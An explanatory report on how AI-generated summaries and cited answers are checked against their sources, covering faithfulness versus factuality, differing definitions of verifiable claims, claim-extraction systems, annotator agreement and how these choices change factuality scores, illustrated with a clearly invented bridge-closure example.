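# Checking AI-generated text against its sources: verifiable and unverifiable claims

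## Checking an answer against its sources

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise documents and to answer questions with links to web pages. In both uses, the output should be based on other text, so a reader can compare the two. Checking an answer against its sources means going through it statement by statement and deciding whether the source supports each one. An editor, a paid annotator who labels examples for a research dataset, or a second language model may do the checking. Much of the work is clerical, but the rest requires judging what a sentence means and how much a reader may infer from a page. Some sentences make no claim that a page could support.

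The *source* is the document or set of passages against which the checker reads the output, such as the news article behind a summary or the web pages behind a cited answer. *Attribution* is the relation between a statement and an identified source that supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) presents an annotation method based on this relation. The method counts a statement as attributable if a reader would accept it with "according to" the source in front of it. In the paper's running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was at the time, and the system answers 25. A Wikipedia paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports that answer, even though it doesn't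 give his age at the release.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### True but unsupported, supported but false

*Faithfulness* is an output's agreement with its source, whether or not the source is right, and *factuality* is its agreement with the world. The distinction is old for this field and still in use. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, sorts "hallucinations", the usual loose term for content that a model has made up or got wrong, into factuality errors and faithfulness errors.

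A statement can be true without being faithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the case of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the contest in 2016. That was correct, and the year appears nowhere in the article. (The BBC journalist's own summary also supplied the year. The model's summary went on to call the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which was neither faithful nor factual.)

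True but unsupported statements were rare in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, where over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. A more recent test suggests that they are common in AI-written search answers. For a 2026 article that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the New York Times asked the startup Oumi to examine the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results. Oumi checked separately whether each answer was correct and whether the cited pages supported its sentences. In February 2026, across 4,326 searches, 91% of the answers were accurate, but 56% of the accurate ones linked to pages that did not completely support them. About 51% of all answers were therefore right but not fully supported. Since no more than 9% were wrong, at least 85% of the answers without full support were right.

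One study counts details added to one-sentence summaries and the other counts whole answers to short factual questions, so the difference between their results does not measure progress. "Completely" is also a strict standard, since one unsupported sentence seems to be enough for an otherwise well-sourced answer to fail. Language models did the judging, and Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Still, a checker who treated missing support as a sign of falsehood would have done well on the 2020 summaries and badly on the search answers.

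The opposite case, supported but false, needs only a bad source. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with himself on top, on the strength of a championship in South Dakota that he had made up. Within a day, as Germain told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. Google's answer cited the first-place finish. Against Germain's page that statement is faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) lists this among the ordinary routes to a wrong answer: correct attribution to a document that contains false information. (Readers who go to that paper should know that it uses "faithfulness" in another sense, for whether a citation reflects the process that actually produced the answer.)

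The two standards can conflict within a single reply. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is factually correct but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reply can't be judged until someone has specified which reference determines whether claims are true, and which text takes precedence when texts conflict. Relative to that reference, a claim can be true, false or unknown, and an output is a hallucination only if it contains at least one false claim. Maynez and colleagues count anything the document doesn't support as a hallucination, which includes the year 2016. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the year is unknown if the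 article is the reference.

### Two meanings of "unverifiable"

Claims in that "unknown" region often get the label "unverifiable", and here the literature uses one word for two quite different situations.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) pooled examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Before comparing any statement with a document, they had a language model read the statement by itself and judge whether anyone could check it. This filter removed about 42% of the examples, including pure opinions and statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where the reader can't tell what "this" refers to. They used a separate label, "not attributable", for statements that passed the filter but lacked support in their document.

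SciHal 2025, a competition in detecting errors in AI-written answers to research questions, uses "unverifiable" to describe how a claim relates to its references. The organisers sort each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*). In an example from their guidelines, the reference reports only that the weather is rainy and windy, while the claim is that rain is causing widespread flooding in the region. The claim counts as unverifiable because the reference doesn't cover flooding, even though a widespread flood would be easy to verify from other sources.

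A dataset of medical tweets combines these meanings under one label. For *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) had annotators look for evidence on 1,448 claims in PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. The annotators labelled a claim "unverifiable" if they found nothing after refining the search for three minutes, which happened with 30.9% of the claims. They also recorded whether they thought a longer search would succeed. For about a fifth of the "unverifiable" claims, they were confident that evidence existed, so the label reflects the time limit. For another quarter, they were confident that no evidence existed. Wührl and colleagues describe those claims as ambiguous or general, which is much closer to what Seo and colleagues meant. For the rest, the annotators could not tell.

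So a reader who meets 42% in one paper, 30.9% in a second and 24.4% in SciHal should not line them up as estimates of the same quantity. (SciHal's figure is odd for a further reason: the organisers had a model plant errors in 65% of the claims before annotation.)

The survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) supplies a practical argument for treating verifiability as a property of the statement. Nobody can know whether evidence is available until somebody has gone looking, so systems that pick out verifiable claims usually ignore availability. The terms below follow that line:

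- A *verifiable claim* is a statement specific and objective enough that evidence could show it true or false.
- An *unverifiable statement* is one that no evidence could settle as worded, such as an opinion, a piece of advice or a remark too vague to test.
- A verifiable claim is *not settled by the source* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. SciHal's "unverifiable" claims mostly belong here.

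*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applies the word "verifiability" to a whole answer. An answer is verifiable in this sense if its citations fully support every statement it makes about the world and each citation supports the statement it accompanies. Liu, Zhang and Liang took the word from Wikipedia's editing policy. In this report's terms, this kind of verifiability is a matter of attribution.

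### An invented example: the Harrow Bridge

The bridge, the council and all the figures in this example are invented. The source is a short news item:

> The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. It closed on 3 March 2025 after inspectors found cracks in two cables. The council approved repairs costing £4.2 million, and the bridge reopened on 3 September 2025.

A language model, asked to summarise the item for travellers, produces this output:

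1. The bridge closed in March 2025 after cracks were found.
2. It was shut for six months.
3. It had opened during the Great Depression.
4. The council approved £4.2 million of repairs, showing its commitment to safety.
5. They later criticised the decision.
6. The bridge is 310 metres long.
7. Travellers should allow extra time.

Nothing here flatly contradicts the news item. A checker looking for errors like "Zac Goldwin" would find none, but most of the sentences take some thought to check.

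Sentence 1 is very easy to check because it leaves out the day and the cables, and everything it does include has a counterpart in the source. Sentence 2 requires the checker to draw an inference rather than just match words, because the words "six months" are not in the source and the interval has to be calculated from two dates. The calculation is easy, since the dates are exactly six months apart.

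Sentence 3 also requires an inference, which depends on the dates of the Great Depression. The source gives the year 1931 but not those dates. Most adult readers will supply them without noticing, so it is unclear whether the source supports the sentence by itself or only when combined with what the reader already knows.

In sentence 4, the sum of money matches the source. The closing phrase, "showing its commitment to safety", is an interpretation of the council's motives, and it isn't clear whether it is a factual claim or just praise. The checker must also decide how to treat a sentence that the source supports only in part.

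Sentence 5 is too ambiguous to compare with the source. "They" might be the councillors, the inspectors or people the output never introduced, and "the decision" might be the closure or the repairs. Sentence 6 is clear, and anyone with a survey drawing could test it, but the source doesn't give a length, so it can't settle the claim. Sentence 7 is advice, which is neither true nor false, although a traveller could fairly take it to imply that there are delays.

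### The steps of a check

Checking an answer takes four steps: finding the checkable content, settling what it means, comparing it with the source and recording a label. Published procedures divide the work slightly differently. Vladika, Mülln and Matthes (2024), in *Enhancing Answer Attribution for Faithful Text Generation with Large Language Models*, split the answer into claims, decide which claims need support, retrieve evidence, and judge how the evidence bears on each claim. Their procedure includes a search because the answers they studied had no sources. When the source is already available, the checker only has to find the right passage in it.

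To find the checkable content, a checker sets aside sentences like number 7 and splits sentences like number 4. Researchers call the splitting *claim extraction*, and it leaves more claims to check than there were sentences. A language model that Vladika and colleagues used for it produced about three claims per sentence.

Splitting also removes claims from their context, so fixing their meaning is a separate step. Vladika and colleagues got claims such as "They ensure the well-being of everyone", which nobody can check without knowing who "they" are. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators decide whether they understood an output before seeing the source. Hiding the source proved crucial for keeping them strict, because a forgiving reader can use it to fill in whatever the output left out. A checker with the news item open may well decide that "they" in sentence 5 are the councillors because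 the item mentions the council.

In practice these two steps overlap, because whether a statement is checkable can depend on how much context the checker has. "He was 25 years old" counts as checkable for Rashkin and colleagues, whose annotators could read the earlier conversation about Harrison. It would fail the filter that Seo and colleagues used, which showed the model one statement without its context and ruled out unclear pronouns.

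The checker compares the claim with the source to decide whether the source supports it. Many researchers treat this as a question of *entailment*. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. The difficulty is deciding how much reasoning and background knowledge the checker may add to the source, as sentences 2 and 3 show.

The last step is to assign a label, and the set of labels determines which differences are recorded. Suppose the output had also wrongly put the reopening in October. Seo and colleagues use two labels, so the wrong month and the 310 metres would both be labelled "not attributable". SciHal's three labels separate them, which helps anyone correcting the summary, because the wrong month has to be removed while the length may only need a better source. However, people do not always apply the labels consistently. In *Natural Language Inference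 Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), whose system won the three-label part of the competition, checked the data by hand and found very similar claims labelled as contradicted in one example and unverifiable in another.

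## What makes a statement verifiable

Most people would agree that evidence could settle the length of the Harrow Bridge but not the advice to allow extra time. The phrase about the council "showing its commitment to safety" is harder to classify, as are predictions, superlatives and statements about what might happen. Researchers who build fact-checking tools have written differing rules for such cases.

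### Working definitions

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) deals mainly with speeches by US governors, which often mix fact and opinion in one sentence. It defines a fact as a statement that someone can objectively verify as true or false from "empirical evidence or reality". A factual claim is a statement that explicitly presents at least one such fact, even inside an opinion. "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" therefore contains a factual claim, because the medical part is still false when it follows "I believe". The word "explicitly" excludes remarks such as "The pizza is delicious", which presupposes that pizza is food but doesn't state it.

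Many sentences have both an objective and a subjective reading, so Ni and colleagues add a test of specificity. A statement is verifiable if it gives a fact-checker enough detail to guide the check. "Birmingham is small" has too little detail. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" specifies which cities to look up, but not whether to compare their area or their population. "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" specifies both the cities and the measure. Specificity comes in degrees, and annotators could answer "maybe" for the middle version and then say whether it was closer to verifiable or unverifiable.

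In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) borrow this definition for Claimify, their system for extracting claims from AI-written answers. They told annotators that a verifiable statement needs enough detail for a fact-checker to know how to identify relevant evidence. The annotators did not have to consider whether such evidence exists.

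*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) takes its definition of a verifiable claim from linguistics. Such a claim describes a single event or state and includes the modifiers readers need to identify the people, things or events in the real world. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" counts as one claim because the date and place belong to the event.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes statements whose meaning depends on context. For example, it treats the claim that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small" as verifiable, although a checker must look up both figures and also decide what counts as small. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reprints the detailed FactBench criteria and uses them to train a model to make checkable claims. Under these criteria, a claim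 must be specific, objective and about the past or present. However, a claim about the future is allowed if it states its own condition, and an evaluative term such as "more viable" is allowed if the wording implies a measurable tendency.

### Where the definitions disagree

Some of the definitions apply to whole sentences and others to individual claims within them, so counts of verifiable content depend on the unit. When a governor is "proud to report" that the state has run projects in almost all 67 counties, Ni and colleagues count the whole sentence as a factual claim. Song and colleagues would extract only the claim about the projects. Metropolitansky and Larson report that 63% of the sentences in a set of AI-written answers contained a factual claim. Song and colleagues instead report the number of claims per sentence, which was 2.08 in biographies by GPT-4 and 0.03 in its stories.

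The criterion "a single event or state" fits a statement about the founding of a company better than an argument about history. Song and colleagues themselves cite the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting that statement into smaller claims would lose its main point, and it isn't clear that "set a precedent" describes a single event.

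A claim can fit the definition and still leave a checker unable to decide whether it is true. Across 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted as verifiable, annotators found that web search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. One of the extracted claims was that a particular journal had published a systematic review in 2019 on sex differences in the effects of nicotine. Annotators marked it as inconclusive because it didn't specify which review, although finding any such review would arguably prove it true.

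The definitions differ most over evaluative words. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators had to ignore them. In a sentence that calls a chief executive "a notable example of strong leadership", only the job title counts as a factual claim. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues check many evaluative statements and label them "undecidable" if the evidence is inconclusive. In their comparison of two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model, both recommended the same guidebook to the Debian operating system. The smaller model called it a guidebook to the basics, which the search results supported. The larger one called it "a solid foundation", which was undecidable because the results included both praise and criticism. A classifier rated 9.4% of the larger model's statements as subjective, against 7.5% of the smaller model's. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say this tendency explains why the larger model didn't score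 better on factual precision.

The choice also changes the score of an individual answer. FactBench's hallucination score is

H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V,

where U is the number of unsupported statements, D the number of undecidable ones and V the number of verifiable statements in the answer. Take an invented answer with nine statements, of which one is unsupported and two are undecidable because of their adjectives. Its score is (1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. If the checker had set the two evaluative statements aside as opinions, the score would have been 1 / √7, or about 0.38. The answer is the same in both cases, and so is its one unsupported statement.

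"Undecidable" covers both vague wording and missing evidence, which repeats the confusion over "unverifiable". *VISTA* (2025), a study of fact-checking in dialogue, contains a clear example of this confusion. Its annotators reclassified 52 conversation turns as unverifiable, but 34 of them contained factual claims that were unsupported or contradicted. Only 18 consisted mainly of subjective remarks or expressions of uncertainty.

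Using more labels can keep unverifiable claims separate from other claims that are hard to judge. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, study whether chatbots agree with users too readily, so they need to know which user claims deserve agreement. They label a claim "unverifiable" only if it concerns a personal experience that no outsider can establish. Claims that lack adequate support, claims that experts dispute, and claims that rest on faith or values each get their own label.

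### Types of statement

The table below sorts common types of sentences by whether evidence could show whether they are true. The generic statement and the personal experience are extracted claims that Song and colleagues' raters objected to. The fiction example is invented, and the rest come from Metropolitansky and Larson.

| Type | Example | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Technological progress should be inclusive. | Not verifiable | It expresses a value |
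| Advice | Try to show appreciation to your friends. | Not verifiable | It is neither true nor false |
| Speculation | AI could lead to advancements in healthcare. | Not verifiable | No outcome would count against it |
| Generic statement | *All My Sons* has key themes. | Not verifiable | It would fit almost any play |
| Author's interpretation | This implies that John Smith is a courageous person. | Not verifiable | It is the writer's conclusion, though Smith's actions may be checkable |
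| Question | What do you think? | Not verifiable | It asserts nothing |
| Introduction to a list | Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as: | Usually not verifiable | The items in the list carry the claims |
| Model's remark about its own search | The search results did not find any indication of X. | Not verifiable by convention | It is about the search, not the subject |
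| Fiction | The dragon landed on the town hall. | Not verifiable | It isn't about the real world |
| Personal experience | My grandpa assembled a TV. | Disputed | It depends on whether records or witnesses exist |

Some of these verdicts follow from the definitions, and others are conventions. Anyone with the search log could test the model's remark about its search results, and an economist could test whether climate change has had "several" economic effects. Metropolitansky and Larson still told annotators that a remark about a failed search contains no verifiable factual claim, and that an introduction to a list usually contains none. A publisher investigating whether a chatbot ran the searches it described would have to treat its remarks about them as claims.

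Researchers disagree more openly about personal experience. Song and colleagues' raters thought a claim extractor should have left out the grandfather's television. Ni and colleagues count a governor's thanks to "my wife of 34 years, First Lady Rose Dunleavy" as a factual claim because it states her name and the length of the marriage. Both sentences are about the speaker's family, but only the governor's marriage is likely to have left a public record. Other people may have seen the grandfather's television, though, so the judgment that no outsider could check a claim is often a guess about what evidence exists.

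A sentence in a new story makes no claim about the world, but a sentence about a published story may. For example, anyone can check Arthur Conan Doyle's books to see whether Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street.

### Predictions, causes, superlatives and motives

Ni and colleagues treat specific pledges and predictions as factual. They would include "We are finally going to fix the darn roads", because people can later see whether at least some of the roads improved, but not "Ensuring society provides a hand up when people need help", which makes no specific promise. Under the FactBench criteria, neither would qualify without a stated condition. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, also groups forward-looking judgements with opinions and recommendations as statements a checker can't verify from the paper alone.

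Part of this disagreement is about when the check takes place. Suppose a news item from June 2025 said that the Harrow Bridge would reopen on 3 September. The prediction names an event and a date, so by 4 September anyone could check whether it came true. In June the claim was verifiable, but no source could yet confirm or refute it. An article from June could still support the claim that the council *planned* to reopen the bridge on that date.

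The word "could" often signals speculation, and Claimify rejected the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" for that reason. "Can" may describe something that already happens. Claimify kept the statement that an explosion can spin a neutron star at up to 600 rotations per second and removed only the description of these speeds as "mind blowing".

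The FactBench criteria count some "could" statements as verifiable if they include a condition. One approved example is that the price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The stated reason is that a checker can use economic principles to assess the scenario's logic. This is a weaker test than checking against evidence, because even if jewellery demand disappeared and the price held steady, a defender could reply that the price still could have dropped.

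Another statement the criteria class as verifiable is that gold could be "more viable" in consumer electronics if its price fell. The statement that obese people without metabolic problems can be healthy is classed as unverifiable, on the ground that "healthy" has no measurable definition. This distinction is hard to defend, because "viable" isn't defined in its sentence either, and doctors have at least as many ways to measure health as engineers have to measure viability.

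Causal claims are more readily treated as verifiable. Ni and colleagues list claims of correlation or causation among their categories of fact, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) includes statements of the form "X causes Y" in its instructions for extracting claims. "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" names a drug and a disease, and a clinical trial can test it. However, a causal claim can still be too vague to verify. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines class "Leveraging AI is essential for maximizing productivity" as an opinion. The sentence doesn't specify whose productivity it means, what use of AI counts or how large an effect would make AI "essential".

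Verifying a causal claim requires evidence for the causal link as well as for the two things it connects. Song and colleagues found that some claims stayed inconclusive because no search result verified the connection between their parts. A report that the Harrow Bridge closed and a report that its cables had cracks would not together establish that the cracks caused the closure.

A superlative is easy to check if it implies a measure. To check "the longest bridge in the county," a checker needs a list of bridges and their lengths. "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" doesn't imply a measure, but Ni and colleagues accept it as verifiable because a checker can consult university rankings and surveys. They consider it even less subjective if the speaker names a ranking. A ranking shows only where MIT stands in that ranking, and a speaker who names none hasn't agreed to be judged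 by one. But excluding superlatives for this reason would rule out many statements that people routinely check. A fair compromise is to check the superlative against a widely used measure and state which one.

Claims about motives are harder to verify. Ni and colleagues discuss a tweet that accuses Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to politicise things and scare people. They class it as unverifiable because the writer is interpreting other people's intentions. Claimify handled a milder case in the same way. It kept the statement that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles and cut the words about this "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization". Sentence 4 of the Harrow Bridge summary has the same structure, so this approach would keep the £4.2 million and cut the council's "commitment to safety".

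Fatahi Bayat and colleagues would probably keep both. In an example they give their model, "The company is committed to quality" counts as a claim, and claims go on to the checking stage. States of mind sometimes leave evidence. Ni and colleagues accept as verifiable a governor's remark that recent years had been "especially trying" for medical staff, since data on workload and stress could bear on it. A motive is easier still to check if the output presents it as a stated reason, such as "the council said it approved the repairs for safety", because the council's statement can show whether it gave that reason.

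### Opinions that a source reports

Suppose a newspaper reviewer calls a film dull. "The reviewer found the film dull" is a factual claim that the review supports, whereas "The film is dull" is an opinion that no evidence could settle. Ni and colleagues likewise count a citation of someone else's words as verifiable.

The bare opinion can also be attributable under Rashkin and colleagues' test, because a reader with the review would accept "According to the review, the film is dull." So a statement can be attributable without being verifiable, and the reverse is also possible, as with the length of the Harrow Bridge. A checker who discarded every opinion before opening the source would therefore miss some serious errors, such as a summary that turned a reviewer's praise into a complaint.

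Removing a phrase that attributes a claim to someone can change what needs checking. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a model that was given text mentioning "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" and extracted the claim that light always travels at a constant speed. They counted this as an error because it turned a statement about one person's view into a general statement about physics. Their example is debatable, since people can only recognise something that is true, and "Einstein's belief" would have been a clearer example.

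Whether an opinion can be verified also depends on whose opinion it is. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), researchers checked AI-written memos about companies against documents such as annual reports. One memo described the "source-grounded investment view" of the retailer Home Depot as "constructive". The researchers labelled this "not applicable" and left it out of the error rate because it was an interpretive judgement with no single value to look up. If the documents had included a broker's note that called the outlook constructive, the statement "the broker takes a constructive view" could have been checked against it.

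### Verifiable and worth checking

Fact-checkers also call some claims *check-worthy*, meaning that they deserve a share of the checkers' limited time. Whether a claim is check-worthy is separate from whether evidence could settle it. For example, one extraction method produced the statement "3.2 is a number" from a longer text. The statement is verifiable, but Song and colleagues' raters saw no need to check it.

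In CheckThat! 2021, a dataset of tweets, Ni and colleagues found check-worthiness labels that did not match whether the tweets could be verified. The dataset marks the tweet about Democrats and the media as worth checking, although Ni and colleagues think no objective evidence could verify it. It marks a tweet about the Italian prime minister's announcement of a national lockdown as not worth checking, although the announcement is easy to verify.

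Some researchers prefer to label verifiability because check-worthiness depends on who is reading and when. A climate scientist may see no need to check that climate change is an immediate and severe threat, while someone who distrusts climate models may want it checked first. A system trained on what was worth checking during the pandemic may overlook claims that matter in the next controversy. But an editor with only an hour can't check every verifiable claim, and verifiability alone isn't enough to decide which to check first.

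One solution is to score the considerations separately. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate AI-generated misinformation from 1 to 5 on several scales. *Checkability* measures whether an article contains specific, falsifiable claims, *harm significance* measures the harm that might result if readers believed it, and *verification cost* measures how much effort a check would take. An article full of precise claims can score high on both checkability and verification cost if checking them would require experts or restricted data. In the Harrow Bridge summary, the reopening date and the opening year are equally easy to check, but an error in the reopening date would do a traveller more harm.

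### How consistently people draw the line

A definition is of limited use if two careful people apply it differently. Metropolitansky and Larson tested how consistently people identify verifiable claims, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which they split into 6,490 sentences. Three people familiar with language technology, one of them an author of the paper, marked whether each sentence contained at least one verifiable factual claim and whether their confidence was high or low. In two practice rounds of nine answers each, they worked alone and then settled their disagreements in discussion. They divided the other 378 answers among themselves so that two people independently labelled each sentence.

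The study measures inter-annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement that the annotators actually showed and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels fell on sentences at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the convention that Huang and colleagues follow, 0.800 or more counts as reliable and 0.667 or more as tentative.

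Agreement between the two annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the main round. For the 82% of main-round sentences where both annotators were confident, it was 0.86.

A rough calculation turns these figures into shares of sentences. If 63% of sentences contain a factual claim, two people labelling at random in that proportion would disagree on 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47%, of them. An alpha of 0.72 then means that annotators disagreed on 28% of 47%, or about 13% of sentences. The same arithmetic gives about 26% for the first practice round and under 7% for the sentences where both were confident. It also implies that on the remaining 18%, where at least one annotator had doubts, they disagreed about 43% of the time. That is barely better than chance. (The calculation assumes the same mix of sentences throughout, so these are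 estimates.)

The rise from 0.44 to 0.72 suggests that a small group can learn to apply the distinction in the same way. The written guidelines apparently weren't enough on their own, since agreement stayed below even the tentative level until the annotators had discussed their differences twice. The improvement may be partly luck, because each practice round covered only nine answers and some answers are harder to label than others.

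Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Annotators who discuss cases together can develop shared habits that another team wouldn't. One of the three annotators had helped write the paper. That author's label prevailed in most of the remaining disagreements, and the author also decided disputes between the other two. The 0.86 figure also needs careful interpretation because it excludes the sentences that people found difficult.

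Ni and colleagues obtained similar levels of agreement with two expert annotators. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.69 on political speeches and 0.58 on tweets about COVID. They attributed most of the disagreements to statements whose verifiability was ambiguous, such as a governor's remark that "evil acts against innocent people" had made residents feel less safe. Such acts surely occurred, but the governor named none, and people may differ on what counts as evil.

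Annotators for *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) judged whether short statements described something a viewer could verify in a video. They agreed 73.7% of the time, uncorrected for chance. The researchers concluded that some annotators were missing subtle claims, so they kept every statement that at least one person had marked as verifiable. Applying that rule to the Copilot answers would have raised the number of sentences counted as containing a factual claim, because one vote in favour would have been enough even when the author voted against.

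## Separating checkable content from opinion, advice and filler

A language model following written instructions usually extracts the claims, so it has to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable statements, which trained annotators found hard to do. Early methods broke every sentence into small statements and sent them all for checking, including opinions. Later methods first remove advice, opinion and other unverifiable statements, but sometimes remove verifiable claims too.

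### Extracting everything

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluates biographies written by language models. It splits each biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden.

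The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are mostly specific and objective, but some opinions still got in. Annotators marked many statements from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 of these and found that five were subjective. One called an actor's achievements as heroic as those of the characters he had played. The chatbot had copied this from Wikipedia, which was quoting a journalist, so its mistake was not saying whose opinion it was.

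SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as evaluating long answers on any subject using Google Search. SAFE extracts statements, rewrites vague references such as "he", and then decides whether each statement is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues point out that its extraction instructions are FActScore's with a brief task description added, so it also extracts everything. It extracted the claim "I am 1000% better" from one text and four overlapping claims about Longwood House from another: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the building weren't a museum, that one error would count three times.

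### Extracting only verifiable claims

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to leave out unverifiable content from the start. It moves through the text with a *sliding window*. Each request to the language model contains one marked sentence, up to three sentences before it and at most one after it. If the text answers a question, the request includes the question too. The model lists the verifiable claims in the marked sentence and uses the other sentences only to make those claims understandable. For the second sentence of the Harrow Bridge summary, "It was shut for six months", the window includes the sentence before, so the model can write "The bridge was shut for six months". If the marked sentence contains only advice, fiction or opinion, the model returns "No verifiable claim".

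Claimify, by Metropolitansky and Larson, does the sorting in a separate stage called Selection, before it splits anything. The model sees the question, the sentence and up to five sentences on each side. The following sentences help it recognise an introduction to a list. It then has three options:

- state that the sentence has no verifiable content;
- return a version with only the verifiable content;
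- return the sentence unchanged.

Claimify asks for this decision three times, and a sentence goes forward only if at least two of the responses find something verifiable.

The second option is for mixed sentences. In the sentence about the neutron star, for example, the model deleted the subjective "mind blowing" and kept the figure of 600 rotations per second. In another sentence, it kept the claim that logging, mining and climate change threaten some organisms and deleted the prediction that these organisms might not survive much longer.

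In sentence 4 of the Harrow Bridge summary, Selection would probably keep the £4.2 million of repairs and delete the "commitment to safety". The deletion would change the verdict from partly supported to fully supported, because the news item supports only the part about repairs. A report that all the extracted claims have support would then be correct, but it would not cover the council's commitment to safety, which travellers would still read in the summary.

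Claimify would drop the whole of sentence 7, the advice to allow extra time. It would probably keep sentence 5, "They later criticised the decision", because the instructions tell the model to assume that a fact-checker can work out unclear words. Claimify deals with ambiguity in a later stage.

Selection can also remove exaggeration that a source might contradict. In one example from Claimify's instructions, the claims that a man was "instrumental in numerous renewable energy initiatives" and had "a pivotal role in Project Green" are reduced to saying that he participated in initiatives and had a role in the project. If the source showed that he had been a junior assistant, a checker working from the rewritten claim would find no error, because a junior assistant could fit that description.

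### What unverifiable content does to a score

Suppose an answer yields 20 statements. The source supports 12 of them, three are verifiable claims without support, and five are opinions. *Precision* is the share of extracted statements that the source supports:

P = S / |C|,

where S is the number of supported claims and |C| is the number extracted. If the extractor keeps everything and the checker counts the opinions as unsupported, precision is 12/20, or 0.60. If the extractor leaves out the opinions, precision is 12/15, or 0.80.

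Precision by itself favours a model that writes one safe sentence and stops. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with *recall*, which here measures whether the answer contains enough supported claims:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. With K = 15, recall is 12/15, or 0.80, with either extraction method. Keeping the opinions gives a score of (2 × 0.60 × 0.80) / 1.40, or about 0.69. Removing them raises the score to 0.80.

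The difference can be larger in practice because Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted per answer in a domain. An extractor that keeps opinions will find more statements in the other answers too. If that raises K to 20, recall and the score both fall to 0.60.

Scores with different values of K are not comparable. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with VeriScore, where the same set of biographies scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29.

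Opinions can also raise a score. A checker may label an opinion supported if it finds the same opinion repeated in the search results. If that happened to all five opinions in the example, precision would rise to 17/20, or 0.85.

An answer that contains only good advice has no supported claims, so its F1@K is zero. Including answers without claims can greatly change a model's average score. Amatya and colleagues tested one model that often gave one-word answers, and VeriScore frequently found no claims in them. On one set of instructions, the model's average precision was 0.101 when answers without claims counted as zero and 0.781 when the researchers left them out.

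### What the extractors keep and what they miss

Song and colleagues checked whether VeriScore extracts more claims from factual writing than from fiction. They had GPT-4 respond to 200 prompts in each of several genres and divided the number of verifiable claims VeriScore extracted by the number of sentences. The ratio was 0.03 for stories, which averaged 34 sentences, so a typical story yielded about one claim. It was 0.92 for general chatbot conversations, 1.90 for answers to history questions and 2.31 for continuations of passages from non-fiction books. This order is sensible, but it doesn't show how many claims VeriScore misses, because an extractor that missed half the claims in every genre would produce the same order.

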